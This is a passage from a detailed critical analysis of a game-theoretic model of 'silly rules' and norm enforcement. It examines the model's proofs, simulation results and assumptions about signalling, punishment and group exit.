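As d approaches 1, the trial becomes longer without limit. The share of punishers among the people she has met therefore gets closer and closer to the true enforcement rate. Meanwhile, the trial becomes safer. Each round is important with probability 1 − d, so the expected number of important interactions during the trial is

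(1 − d) × 1/√(1 − d) = √(1 − d)

which approaches zero. At a density of 0.99, the trial takes 10 rounds and she can expect 0.1 important interactions. At 0.9999, it takes 100 rounds and she can expect 0.01. She sees ten times as many people and takes a tenth of the risk. (The printed proof writes G, the set of all interactions, at this step, where it should have G′, the set of important ones.)

The square root works because it grows without limit as d approaches 1, but more slowly than 1/(1 − d). Any other length that does this would also work. A trial of fixed length, say ten rounds, would become safe as d increased, but she could never learn more than ten people could show her. A trial lasting 1/(1 − d) rounds would give her plenty of information, but she could always expect one important interaction during it.

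The appendix leaves out two details. First, a member who decides to stay receives most of her reward after the trial, when it is worth less to her. This doesn't matter, because she discounts less between rounds as the density rises. With γ at 0.9, a payoff after the trial keeps 99% of its value at a density of 0.99 and 99.9% at a density of 0.9999. Second, she may still make the wrong decision after a long trial if θ is very close to one half. But membership is then worth almost nothing either way, so the mistake makes little difference to her.

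The simple plan therefore gives her, in the limit, everything that perfect information would. Since the best plan lies between the two, the value of perfect information must go to zero. For the member with counts of 1.2:0.8, the calculation gives these upper limits:

| Density | Rounds in the trial | Important interactions expected | Perfect information is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
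| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a density of 0.99, for example, the simple plan is worth 1.70, 0.11 less than perfect information. The best plan would do better, so the true values are lower than those in the table. Still, a density of 0.99 means 99 silly interactions for every important one, and 0.9999 means 9,999. A group could have that many only if they put almost no burden on its members.

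### Whether more silly rules are always better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a higher density of silly rules is "strictly better" when signalling is free, and they conclude from Proposition 2 that members will prefer an environment with many silly rules. The proposition shows only that a member of a group with enough silly rules does almost as well as someone with perfect information. Her expected payoff could still be lower at a density of 0.4 than at 0.3 and approach the same limit as the density rises further.

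An argument that the paper does not give can fill the gap. A member can always ignore what she sees. If we treat γ as the probability that the group carries on after an important interaction, and assume that it always carries on after a silly one, the average probability of another round is d + (1 − d)γ. This equals γ_d, so her decisions and expected payoffs are the same as in the original model.

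If she joins a group with a density of 0.9, she can ignore every silly interaction and leave at the same point where she would have left a group with no silly rules. Since the silly interactions don't lower her payoff or bring the end any closer, she can expect the same payoff as in that group. Using the extra information when it helps can only raise her expected payoff.

The same reasoning works for any two densities. At a density of 0.75, three in four interactions are silly. If she ignores two-thirds of the silly ones, chosen at random, equal numbers of silly and important interactions remain, as at a density of 0.5. So when signalling is free, a higher density never makes a member worse off, as long as she uses her information well.

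Adding silly rules makes a member better off if staying is already worth something to her, because the additional interactions might produce a long run of non-punishers, which would prompt her to leave before the next important interaction. But a member who starts with counts of 1:100 will leave at once whether the density of silly rules is 0 or 0.1, and gets nothing in either case. "Strictly better" is therefore too strong as a general statement, although at a high enough density even she would gain by staying for a while to observe the group.

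### Five observations and fifty

The benefit is easier to see at a realistic density. Suppose the true enforcement rate is 0.6, so the group is worth belonging to, but a belief shock has left a member with counts of 1.2:0.8. She watches for five timesteps before making up her mind. In that time she will meet five people if the group has no silly rules, and fifty if the density is 0.9. She can expect five important interactions in either group, so the risk is the same.

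After five meetings, her estimate is (1.2 + k)/7, where k is the number of punishers among the five. It is below one half if k is 2 or less, which happens with probability 0.32. After fifty meetings, her estimate is (1.2 + k)/52, which is below one half if k is 24 or less. This happens with probability 0.06. Out of a hundred members in her position, about 32 would wrongly leave the group without silly rules, and about 6 the group with them. With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, each member who wrongly leaves gives up future membership worth 1 on average.

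More observations also make the opposite mistake less likely. If the true rate were 0.4, she would wrongly stay with probability 0.32 after five meetings and 0.10 after fifty. The 0.10 is higher than 0.06 because her starting counts slightly favour staying. If she met 25 punishers and 25 non-punishers, her estimate would be 26.2/52, just over one half.

These figures assume that she decides only after all five timesteps. She would do much worse if she left as soon as her estimate fell below one half, which happens the first time she has met more non-punishers than punishers. In a good group, with an enforcement rate of 0.6, the probability that this will ever happen is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The density of silly rules doesn't change that probability, because she learns the same from both kinds of interaction. More silly rules would only harm her by making her leave the good group sooner.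 In a bad group, with a rate of 0.4, she would be certain to leave eventually, and more silly rules would reduce her losses by making her leave sooner.

A member who thinks ahead may stay even when she expects to lose from the next round, because she will learn nothing more once she leaves. Suppose the first person she meets is a non-punisher, so that her counts are 1.2:1.8 and her estimate is 0.4. She could stay for one more round, then leave for good if she meets another non-punisher and stay for ever if she meets a punisher. In a group without silly rules, she loses 0.1 on average in the extra round. But she has a 40% chance of meeting a punisher, which would raise her estimate to 0.55 and make staying worth 0.5. That reward comes one round later, so it is discounted by 0.9 and adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 on average. She therefore expects to gain 0.08 by staying, even though she thinks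 the group is probably bad.

At a density of 0.9, the loss from the extra round is only 0.01, because an important rule has a one-in-ten chance of applying. The possible reward is almost the same, and her expected gain rises to about 0.19.

How far ahead a member should look depends on her discount factor. Fristedt and Berry (1988), in *Optimality of myopic stopping times for geometric discounting*, studied a gambler who wins or loses 1 in each round and whose belief takes the same form as the member's two counts. They proved that if the gambler's discount factor is below a certain limit, she should quit as soon as her expected payoff for the next round is negative. The rule does not always hold above that limit. The adjusted factor γ_d gets closer to 1 as the density of silly rules rises, so with enough of them a member should often stay even when her estimate is below one half.

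Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, proved more generally that, in stopping problems of this kind, a more patient person never stops earlier than a less patient one. Their theorem compares people who face the same payoffs, whereas a higher density of silly rules also lowers the average payoff per round. When signalling is free, this doesn't affect the decision, because all the expected payoffs shrink in the same proportion and the value of leaving stays at zero. A member of a group with more silly rules will therefore meet at least as many people before she gives up on it. She may still leave after less time, because she meets them faster.

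## Simulated groups with many and few silly rules

When signalling imposes no burden, a higher density of silly rules never makes a member worse off. But that result comes from analysing one member at a time and leaves out the burden on punishers. To study whole groups and include that burden, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a random process many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

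### The design

Every simulated group starts with 100 members, who interact in rounds as the model describes. R, the victim's possible gain or loss under an important rule, is 1. Nobody can join, so a group can only keep its size or shrink. It counts as surviving while it has at least two members. The baseline experiment simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of density and signalling cost.

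The simulations compare groups over the same number of timesteps, so that members of every group can expect the same number of important interactions. Over 250 timesteps, a member who stays has about 250 interactions in total if there are no silly rules, and about 2,500 if the density of silly rules is 0.9.

The text of both versions gives 20 evenly spaced densities, but a caption gives 40 between 0 and 0.95. Twenty is probably right, because 20 values over that range would be exactly 0.05 apart and would include 0.9, the density for the paper's main result. No conclusion depends on which number is correct. Neither version gives the discount factor or the range of signalling costs, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess them.

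The three experiments differ in the true enforcement rate and in how firmly members hold their initial belief about it:

| True enforcement rate | Settled belief (30:20) | Shaken belief (1.2:0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (membership pays) | Baseline | Test of robustness |
| 0.4 (membership does not pay) | Not reported | Test of adaptability |

### When members are already sure of the group

In the baseline experiment, members estimate the enforcement rate correctly and with little uncertainty. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapse quickly, while those with the fewest keep their size for the whole run. As the signalling cost falls, groups with more silly rules begin to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that silly rules are merely a burden when they provide no useful information.

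These members have very little to learn. A member with counts of 30:20 needs to meet eleven more non-punishers than punishers before her estimate falls below one half. In a group with an enforcement rate of 0.6, the probability that this will ever happen is (2/3)¹¹, or about 1%. Silly rules could therefore keep about one member in a hundred from leaving by mistake, but they would lower every punisher's payoff in every silly interaction.

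In the baseline experiment, when the cost was 0.02, the groups with the fewest silly rules kept their size best. This result does not support the claim by Wynn and colleagues that silly rules are essential to stability.

In the simulations, signals probably lowered a punisher's payoff in both of her roles, as the text describes. If the program had used the faulty payoff formulas printed in the conference version, signals would not have reduced her payoff on average, and nothing would have made the dense groups collapse.

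### How much density a group can afford

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that silly rules help if signalling reduces payoffs by a small enough amount. They do not calculate that amount, but the payoffs imply a rough limit.

Suppose members know that the enforcement rate is 0.6. Since a member is the victim in half of her important interactions, she can expect to gain ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 per timestep. A punisher also has to signal in all 1/(1 − d) of her interactions, which costs her c/(1 − d). She breaks even when the two amounts are equal:

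c/(1 − d) = 0.1, or d = 1 − 10c

The break-even density is 0.8 if signalling costs 0.02, and 0.995 if it costs 0.0005.

| Density | Interactions per timestep | Punisher's net gain per timestep, c = 0.02 | Punisher's net gain per timestep, c = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.0995 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.099 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.0975 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

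This agrees with the baseline experiment. At a cost of 0.02, punishers in the densest groups lose by staying, and once they leave, the others have nobody to protect them. The lower cost, 0.0005, appears in the title of the preprint's plot for the adaptability experiment. At that cost, even a density of 0.95 reduces a punisher's gain by only a tenth.

The limit also depends on the enforcement rate, θ. The break-even density is 1 − c/(θ − ½), where c is the signalling cost. If c is 0.02, a group with θ = 0.8 breaks even at a density of 0.93, but a group with θ = 0.55 breaks even at only 0.6. A group whose rate is barely above one half would be the hardest for its members to judge, yet it can sustain the fewest silly rules.

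A group may be able to sustain silly rules even when it would be better off without them. If members already know the enforcement rate, the group does best with no silly rules. If they are unsure, the information from silly rules has some value, but the burden of producing the signals may outweigh it.

Suppose again that a member has counts of 1.2:0.8 in a group whose true rate is 0.6. She watches for five timesteps, then leaves if her estimate is below one half and otherwise stays for ever. With γ at 0.9, her expected total before signalling costs is 0.81 without silly rules and 0.97 at a density of 0.9, where she is less likely to leave by mistake. If she is a punisher, her signalling costs are about 8c without silly rules and 97c with them. The silly rules therefore benefit her only if c is below about 0.002, although her total with them would stay positive up to a c of about 0.01. A non-punisher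 has no signalling costs, so she benefits from the silly rules whatever the value of c, as long as the punishers stay.

### After an unfounded loss of confidence

In the robustness experiment, the enforcement rate is still 0.6, but members begin with counts of 1.2:0.8. When the signalling cost is low, about 75% of the groups with a density of 0.9 still exist after 250 timesteps, with an average population of 50. Fewer of the sparser groups survive, and those that do lose most of their members before their size settles. The paper plots three densities but gives figures in the text only for 0.9. If the 75% survival rate comes from 1,000 groups, as in the baseline, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance is a much smaller worry than the model's assumptions.

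The result supports the claim that silly rules make groups more robust, but even at a density of 0.9, a quarter of the groups collapse and at least half of all members leave groups that were worth belonging to when the experiment began. The total loss depends on whether the average size of 50 includes collapsed groups. According to the caption, it covers all 1,000 groups, so the surviving groups average about 67 members. If it covers only the survivors, about 38 of every 100 original members remain.

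This many collapses would be very unlikely if members left independently. If each had a 50% chance of leaving, a group of 100 would almost never shrink to one member or none. Some departures must therefore make others more likely, probably by lowering the share of punishers among those who remain.

Dense groups may not have the advantage at first, since the caption describes them as overtaking the sparser groups as the number of interactions increases. This makes sense because members of a group with a density of 0.9 meet about ten people in the first timestep, so those misled by early bad luck tend to leave almost immediately. In a group without silly rules, the same departures are spread over a longer period.

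*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) suggests that silly rules may emerge in human societies because they make groups more robust. For this, belief shocks would have to be frequent or damaging enough to justify the burden of silly rules in calm periods, when members learn almost nothing from them. The 2018 simulations cannot show whether they are, because they start some groups with a shaken belief and others with a settled one but never follow a group through a long calm period interrupted by occasional shocks.

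### When enforcement really has failed

In the adaptability experiment, members start with the same shaken belief, but the true enforcement rate is lowered to 0.4. Their initial estimate is still 0.6, so at first they overestimate enforcement. Each member now loses 0.1 per timestep on average by staying, and punishers lose more because signalling reduces their payoff. Most of the dense groups collapse within a few timesteps, while the sparser ones take much longer.

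To see why, suppose a member leaves as soon as she has met more non-punishers than punishers. At an enforcement rate of 0.4, this takes five meetings on average. Without silly rules, those meetings take five timesteps, and she can expect to lose 0.5. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, they take half a timestep, and she can expect to lose 0.05.

Members who think ahead will stay for more meetings than this, especially in dense groups. In the simulated settings, their patience does not cancel out the advantage of meeting people faster, though in principle it could.

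Signalling costs don't explain the difference either. At a cost of 0.0005 and a density of 0.9, a punisher loses 0.005 per timestep to signalling, a twentieth of what she loses through poor enforcement. At a cost of 0.02, dense groups collapse quickly even when enforcement is good, so a quick collapse would not show that members had learned anything. Together, the two experiments provide the evidence for learning, because dense groups last longer than sparse ones when the enforcement rate is 0.6 and collapse sooner when it is 0.4.

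The paper reports no experiment in which enforcement fails while members remain confident. Such hidden decay could affect the legal order in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, and silly rules should be especially useful against it. If the true enforcement rate is 0.4, a member with counts of 30:20 needs 55 meetings on average before her estimate falls below one half. Ignoring discounting, signalling costs and any change in the enforcement rate as others leave, she would lose about 5.5 in a group without silly rules and 0.55 in one with a density of 0.9. Silly rules therefore save her about 5, whereas they would save her 0.45 if her belief had been shaken at the start.

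### What the model predicts about group size

Every group in these experiments starts with 100 members, and the outcome is how many it keeps. The model therefore predicts that, if signalling is a small burden, a group with many silly rules will retain more members after an unfounded belief shock than a group with few. It does not predict that large groups will adopt more silly rules than small ones.

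Even the prediction about retention applies only in some circumstances. If members are confident in the group and signalling is burdensome, silly rules make the group smaller. They also make it shrink faster if enforcement has really failed. A survey comparing the sizes of real groups with the number of their silly rules would therefore test the model only if it also recorded how burdensome enforcement was and whether members had recently lost confidence.

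The accuracy of an estimate depends mainly on the number of observations, so people in a large group need about as many to judge it as people in a small one. If the true rate is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.22 after five meetings and 0.07 after fifty, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. The model's members also treat each meeting as a fresh draw, so their calculations don't depend on the group's size.

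*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms in simulated societies of language models, offers a loose parallel, though it did not involve silly rules. Enlarging the population had little effect on the main results as long as the groups in which agents interacted stayed the same size.

Very small groups may need silly rules less if their members recognise one another. Someone who already knows that her neighbour is a punisher learns nothing from seeing him signal again, and once she has met everybody, she knows the enforcement rate exactly. With random pairing, a member of a group of 10 needs about 25 meetings on average to meet all the others, while a member of a group of 100 needs about 510. In the smaller group, she could learn the enforcement rate from important interactions alone in about 25 timesteps. This is an inference from the mathematics of sampling, and the simulations do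 not test it. It also implies that the need for silly rules should stop growing once a group is too large for members to know more than a small part of it.

Close-knit groups may also find it easier to maintain punishment. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) describes simulated populations of 1,000 in which individuals always knew their neighbours' reputations for punishing. Responsible third-party punishment evolved only when social ties were strong and individuals could not easily move. If the same is true of people, small, settled communities could enforce their rules more reliably and have less need for extra evidence of enforcement.

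A few chance departures affect a small group more than a large one. If six of a group's ten members are punishers and two of them leave, the enforcement rate falls to one half. In a group of 100 with the same initial rate, twenty punishers would have to leave to produce the same drop. A small group might therefore collapse after a shock that a larger one would survive, but the simulations cannot show this because they all start with groups of the same size.

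### Whether a quick collapse is adaptation

When a group is no longer worth belonging to, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define its adaptability as how quickly it collapses. This makes sense for members, who lose more the longer they stay. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, likewise warn that resilience is not always good, because a harmful state can also be very resilient.

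But Walker and colleagues use "adaptability" to mean the capacity of people in a system to influence its resilience, and "transformability" to mean the capacity to build a fundamentally new system once the old one has become untenable. Their example of transformability is south-eastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had damaged the rangeland. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies, which removed the livestock and fences and ran tourism and hunting collectively. The members of a simulated group have neither capacity. They can't improve enforcement, and the model doesn't include any new group they might join after leaving.

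*Legible Normativity*, the abstract of an earlier conference talk by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, describes part of the result more exactly. It says that silly rules let agents judge "more accurately and quickly" whether others enforce the important rules, and the simulations support this claim about individuals. It also says that groups with many silly rules adapt more quickly when enforcement becomes unsustainable, but in the simulations such groups only break up more quickly.

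The difference matters if the group could be repaired. Suppose 40 of its 100 members are punishers, and 20 of the others could be persuaded to become punishers. Each member would then gain 0.1 per timestep, apart from signalling costs, which would be worth 1 in total with γ at 0.9. Since leaving is worth 0, members would do better to repair the group than to leave it, as long as the repair reduced each member's payoff by less than 1. Members can't repair the group in the model because nobody ever changes type.

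Easy exit can also make a group less likely to fix its problems. The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where "exit" means leaving an organisation and "voice" means complaining to improve it. Lowenstein (2025) traces the book to Hirschman's observation that Nigeria's railways performed poorly but there was no clamour for reform. The most dissatisfied freight customers, who had the most reason to complain to the railways, had switched to private lorries and no longer did so. In the silly-rules model, too, the first to leave tend to be those who have seen the most evidence of failure, and a higher density of silly rules makes them leave sooner.

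The effect can go the other way, however. *Taking Voice Seriously* predicts that leaders will respond to discontent both when members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all, with the difficult cases in between. It also says that limited opportunities to leave can encourage collective action, from which leaders learn what has gone wrong. If members could complain or reform the group, silly rules might help them notice the problem while there was still time to act. Whether the group then recovered or collapsed would depend on what members could do about the problem, and in the simulations they can only leave.

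The model also assumes that the value of leaving is 0, but life outside a group might be dangerous or lonely. If it were worth -0.2 per timestep, a person would be better off staying as long as the enforcement rate was above 0.3. Members of a group with a rate of 0.4 who knew this would have good reason to stay, and silly rules would help them see that enforcement was still good enough. But members who had never lived elsewhere might overestimate life outside. They would learn about the group from its silly rules but not about the alternative, so they might leave sooner and regret it.

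## Which assumptions the result depends on

The value of life outside the group determines how much enforcement a member needs. Whether silly rules can show her how much enforcement there is depends on other assumptions about who punishes, whether their signals are true, and what everyone already knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state most of these assumptions and adopt some only to keep the calculations manageable.

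### Punishing bare heads and punishing theft

In the model, a bystander who would punish someone for going bareheaded would also punish a thief. Every observation is therefore equally informative, whichever rule it involves, so a member needs only one pair of counts for all the rules.

Suppose instead that 40% of a group punish every violation, another 30% punish only breaches of silly rules, and the rest punish nothing. Membership doesn't pay, because a thief has nothing to fear from 60% of bystanders. But a member who watches how bystanders treat breaches of silly rules will see 70% of them punish. If she adds all her observations together at a density of 0.9, the rate she sees will approach 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. (This example changes the model slightly. Members judge a bystander by how she treats the rule that applies, and not by a signal she sends before anyone knows which rule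 it is.)

The combined rate is above one half at any density above one-third. From there on, extra silly rules make her surer of a false belief. The last column of the table shows how often a member with a shaken belief (counts of 1.2:0.8) would rightly leave this group if she decided after five timesteps:

| Density | Meetings in five timesteps | Combined rate | Probability that she rightly leaves |
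|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.67 | less than 0.01 |

Members can also make the opposite mistake. If 60% of a group would punish theft but half of those people ignore the dress code because they think it is pointless, the combined rate at a density of 0.9 is 0.33, so members would abandon a group that protects them well.

A more careful member could estimate the two rates separately. What she learned from silly rules would then help only as far as the rates are correlated, meaning that groups which reliably enforce their silly rules also tend to enforce their important ones. Let ρ be this correlation, which is 0 if the rates are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Even if she knew the silly-rule rate perfectly, a straight-line prediction from it would remove only a share ρ² of the variance (a measure of uncertainty)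 in her belief about the important-rule rate. For a member whose counts add up to 2, n encounters under important rules remove a share n/(n + 2) on average. The two are equal when

n = 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between the two rates | Important encounters that would teach her as much as unlimited silly ones |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 98 |

With a correlation of 0.5, she would learn more from one encounter involving an important rule than from any number involving silly rules. According to Proposition 2, the value of perfect information disappears as the density approaches 1. This would no longer hold for any correlation below 1, because some uncertainty about the important rules would always remain.

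The two enforcement rates need not be equal if a member knows the gap between them. If the rate for silly rules is always 30 percentage points higher, she can subtract 30 points to get the rate for important rules. But she could learn the size of the gap only from encounters involving important rules, and the gap would have to stay the same through whatever reduced her confidence in enforcement.

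Another reply is that people can't punish selectively if they can't tell the two kinds of rule apart. *Societal and technological progress*, an online essay, assumes that people generally find this difficult, because breaking either kind of rule brings the same social punishment. This may be true of many moral customs, but it is less plausible for theft, since the victim knows she has lost something. People might also be selective for other reasons. For example, a devout member might punish only breaches of religious rules, some of which protect people and some of which don't. If members couldn't tell silly rules from important ones, they couldn't keep separate counts either, so they would have no defence against the mistakes described above.

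The most promising reply comes from Hadfield and Weingast's legal theory, in which people punish to show support for a whole system of rules. People with this motive have a reason to enforce all the rules, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Signals that are cheap and true

The model assumes that a punisher's signal is always true. The signal also has to reduce her payoff only slightly, because she sends it in every interaction. If each signal reduces her payoff by 0.02, she loses by staying in the group once the density of silly rules rises above 0.8. But signals that take so little to send are usually easy to fake, so the first assumption may not hold in real groups.

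Nobody in the model has a reason to fake a signal, because a bystander gains nothing by being taken for a punisher. For the same reason, nobody has a reason to give anything up to send a true signal, and punishers do so only because the model requires it. If signalling brought some reward, such as respect or better trading partners, non-punishers would want that reward too and might bluff to get it. In a group where 40% are punishers and a third of the others bluff, members would see signals from 60% and conclude that the group was sound. Victims would be safe if scofflaws believed the bluffs and kept the rules, but they would lose more often than the signals suggested if scofflaws knew they were bluffs.

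Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend the assumption of honest signals by citing *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010). That paper models groups of 18 that last 25 periods on average. In the first period, members who are willing to punish give up some of their payoff to signal it. Everyone then decides whether to contribute to a joint project. Punishers punish those who don't contribute only if enough others have signalled to make up a quorum. Otherwise they refuse to contribute, punish nobody and lose only what they gave up to signal. Punishing together also reduces each punisher's loss. In the main calculations, when four people punish a free-rider together, each loses one-sixteenth of what a lone punisher would lose.

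Boyd and colleagues add a "liar" to find out how much signaling must reduce the signaler's payoff. A liar signals and contributes in the first period but leaves the punishing to others. His false signal can complete the quorum, so he benefits while others reduce their own payoffs to enforce cooperation. Lying spreads if a liar's expected payoff in the first period is higher than an ordinary non-punisher's, so signaling must reduce his payoff enough to prevent this. In the main calculations, signaling reduces a player's payoff one and a half times as much as contributing in one period, and exactly as much as being punished.

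In the 2010 model, signals are honest because they are costly. In the silly-rules simulations with a signal cost of 0.0005, that cost is one two-thousandth of what the victim stands to gain or lose, so the 2010 result gives no reason to expect honest signals there.

A defender could point out that members of Boyd and colleagues' groups signal only once. Averaged over 25 periods, signaling lowers a member's payoff by 6% as much as contributing does, so a signal can be a serious loss for a liar and still be a small burden in the long run. Members of real groups may also prove themselves once, for example through a painful initiation. But if everyone then knows who the punishers are, no one needs to keep watching them, and silly rules lose most of their purpose, though they would still be useful in a group with many newcomers.

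Signals that are easy to send can also be honest if bluffers are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a bluffer gains 0.01 in each interaction and loses 1 when someone exposes her. She loses on average if she is exposed more than once in a hundred interactions. Silly rules could be very useful here, because breaking one, for example by going bareheaded, tests a supposed punisher without hurting anyone. But this works only if people sometimes break rules in front of those who claim they will punish, and in the silly-rules model they never do.

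The 2010 paper by Boyd and colleagues shows that free-riders cannot drive punishers out of the population. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cite it for the stronger claim that non-punishers cannot free-ride on punishers. In the 2010 model they can, because a non-punisher in a group with more punishers than the quorum requires enjoys the same cooperation without signalling or punishing. When Boyd and colleagues add people who contribute once enough others have signalled but never punish, these people replace the ordinary non-punishers, and the share of punishers stays about the same.

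This stability depends on the quorum and on the savings from punishing together. The silly-rules model has neither, since each interaction has only one bystander, who punishes whether or not anyone else does. Boyd and colleagues also assume that group members punish only those who fail to contribute, although they note that participants in experiments sometimes punish cooperative members too. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) removes that restriction, and its title gives the result.

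### Who leaves first

Members of the simulated groups assume that the enforcement rate never changes, but it is likely to fall as people leave, because signals reduce only punishers' payoffs.

In a group with an enforcement rate of 0.6, a signalling cost of 0.02 and a density of 0.9, a punisher loses 0.1 per timestep while a non-punisher gains 0.1. If the group has 100 members and 20 of its 60 punishers leave, the enforcement rate drops to 40/80, or 0.5, and membership is worth nothing even to non-punishers. If ten more punishers leave, the rate drops to 30/70, or about 0.43, and each non-punisher loses 0.07 per timestep. Non-punishers may take a long time to notice this, because they give their oldest observations as much weight as their newest.

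The model doesn't include payments between members, but real groups may reward people who enforce their rules, with praise or money. A punisher who leaves avoids losing 0.1 per timestep, but the other 99 members lose about 0.4 in total because the enforcement rate falls for all of them. They would therefore benefit from paying her to stay. When the density of silly rules is 0.9, the group can't afford to do this for every punisher, because the 60 punishers lose 6 per timestep between them and the 40 non-punishers gain only 4. Payments would still raise the highest density the group could sustain from 0.8 to 0.88.

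If the signalling cost is 0.0005, a punisher gains 0.095 per timestep and a non-punisher gains 0.1, so neither has much more reason to leave than the other. The simulations favouring silly rules used low signalling costs and so avoided a large difference in incentives to leave, but signals are also hardest to keep honest when the cost is this low.

In very small groups, punishers have more reason than non-punishers to leave, even if signals are free, because a punisher can't act as a bystander for herself. If six members of a group of ten are punishers, each of them has five punishers among her nine possible partners, while a non-punisher has six. The punisher gains 0.06 per timestep and the non-punisher 0.17. In a group of 100 with the same enforcement rate, the difference is only 0.01.

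The option to leave can help punishers. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses a model by Hauert and colleagues in which people can opt out of a joint project and live by some solitary activity. This option allows punishers to become more common when they start out rare. People opt out when nearly everyone is free-riding, and cooperators can later spread among those who have opted out. This recovery can't happen in the silly-rules model, because nobody who leaves comes back and nobody new can join.

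Allowing the enforcement rate to change also gives members a better reason to have silly rules. If the rate is fixed, a long-settled member has little left to learn, and silly rules are mostly a burden. If it drifts, her old observations become less informative and she has to keep replacing them. For example, if only the last five timesteps are a reliable guide, then at any time she is judging the group by about five meetings if it has no silly rules, and by about fifty if their density is 0.9. Silly rules would then be useful in calm periods as well as after a shock, as long as the change in the rate affected both silly and important rules.

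### Seeing enforcement when nobody is punished

Scofflaws in the model break rules only in front of non-punishers, so punishment never occurs. Members see someone signal that they are ready to punish, followed by compliance that depends on that signal.

If the signals were missing or unreliable, members would have to judge bystanders by how scofflaws behaved in front of them. That would be hard, because many people obey rules from habit and not only out of fear. Suppose that 80% of scofflaws would obey a rule no matter who was watching. Members would then see compliance in 92% of interactions in a group with an enforcement rate of 0.6, and in 88% in a group with a rate of 0.4. Telling the two groups apart would take about nine times as many observations as it would if nobody obeyed from habit. That would use up nearly all the extra observations that a density of 0.9 provides.

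The comparison between groups with many and few silly rules might still come out the same. If habit is as strong for important rules, such as the one against stealing, as it is for silly ones, everyone learns more slowly, and members of the group with more silly rules still learn ten times as fast as the others. But habit may well be stronger in dress and food, which people deal with every day, than where they stand to gain by breaking a rule. If so, an observation under a silly rule is weaker evidence of whether the group enforces its important rules.

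In reality, people do break rules, because children and newcomers make mistakes and some people find obedience harder than others do. Boyd and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a tenth of people fail to cooperate even when they expect punishment. If scofflaws in the silly-rules model also broke a tenth of the rules they would otherwise have kept, members could see real punishment, and would see it ten times as often at a density of 0.9 as without silly rules. Most of these violations would harm nobody. This is probably the best defence of silly rules against the objection that enforcement is invisible.

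However, silly rules are a greater burden on punishers if some scofflaws break rules in front of them, because punishers then have to punish as well as signal. Punishing often lowers the punisher's own payoff, as Bowles, Boyd and colleagues argue in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. With an enforcement rate of 0.6 and a tenth of scofflaws breaking rules in front of punishers, a member's gain from important interactions falls from 0.1 to 0.04 per timestep. A punisher is the bystander in half of her interactions, so at a silly-rule density of 0.9 she has to punish someone every two timesteps on average. Even if signaling takes nothing from her payoff, she loses by staying in the group if each punishment lowers it by more than 0.08, compared with 0.8 without silly rules.

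Members can also learn about punishment they didn't see. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* notes that third parties often punish through gossip about the violation and who committed it. It adds that people with a shared cultural background rarely seem confused about which actions are sanctions or whom they target. A single scolding could therefore inform a whole village. But a member who hears about it from ten people still has evidence about only one punisher, and she may mistake it for evidence about ten. Gossip also requires very little of the speaker, so it is weak evidence that the speaker would do anything more.

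Rare punishment also makes rules harder to learn, because people learn them partly by seeing others punished for breaking them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* describes sanctions as signals to bystanders about what is acceptable. If everyone complied and nobody explained the rules, a newcomer would have trouble telling a rule from a shared habit.

### Rules that people dispute or do not know

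The model avoids this problem by giving every member perfect knowledge of the rules from the start.

Members can misread one another if they don't know which acts the others consider wrongful. For example, a member might judge people by how they react to violations, when a quarter of the acts she considers wrongful are acceptable to everyone else. Punishers ignore those acts, so she mistakes them for non-punishers. If the true enforcement rate is 0.6, she sees a rate of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and concludes that the group is not worth belonging to. More silly rules would only make her more certain of this. Wynn and colleagues add that it is often not explicit which rule a sanction is for, so an onlooker may not know why someone is being punished.

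People who grew up in a group probably make few such mistakes. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, children react negatively to violators at two or three, and by six some will give something up to punish selfishness. The assumption is weaker for immigrants and for groups whose rules are changing. This may be when members lose confidence in one another and most need the information that silly rules are supposed to provide.

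Disagreement over whether a rule should exist could do more damage. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) shows how an unpopular law can weaken the enforcement of other laws. Its model has a government, but the government catches only some offenders itself and otherwise relies on people to report one another.

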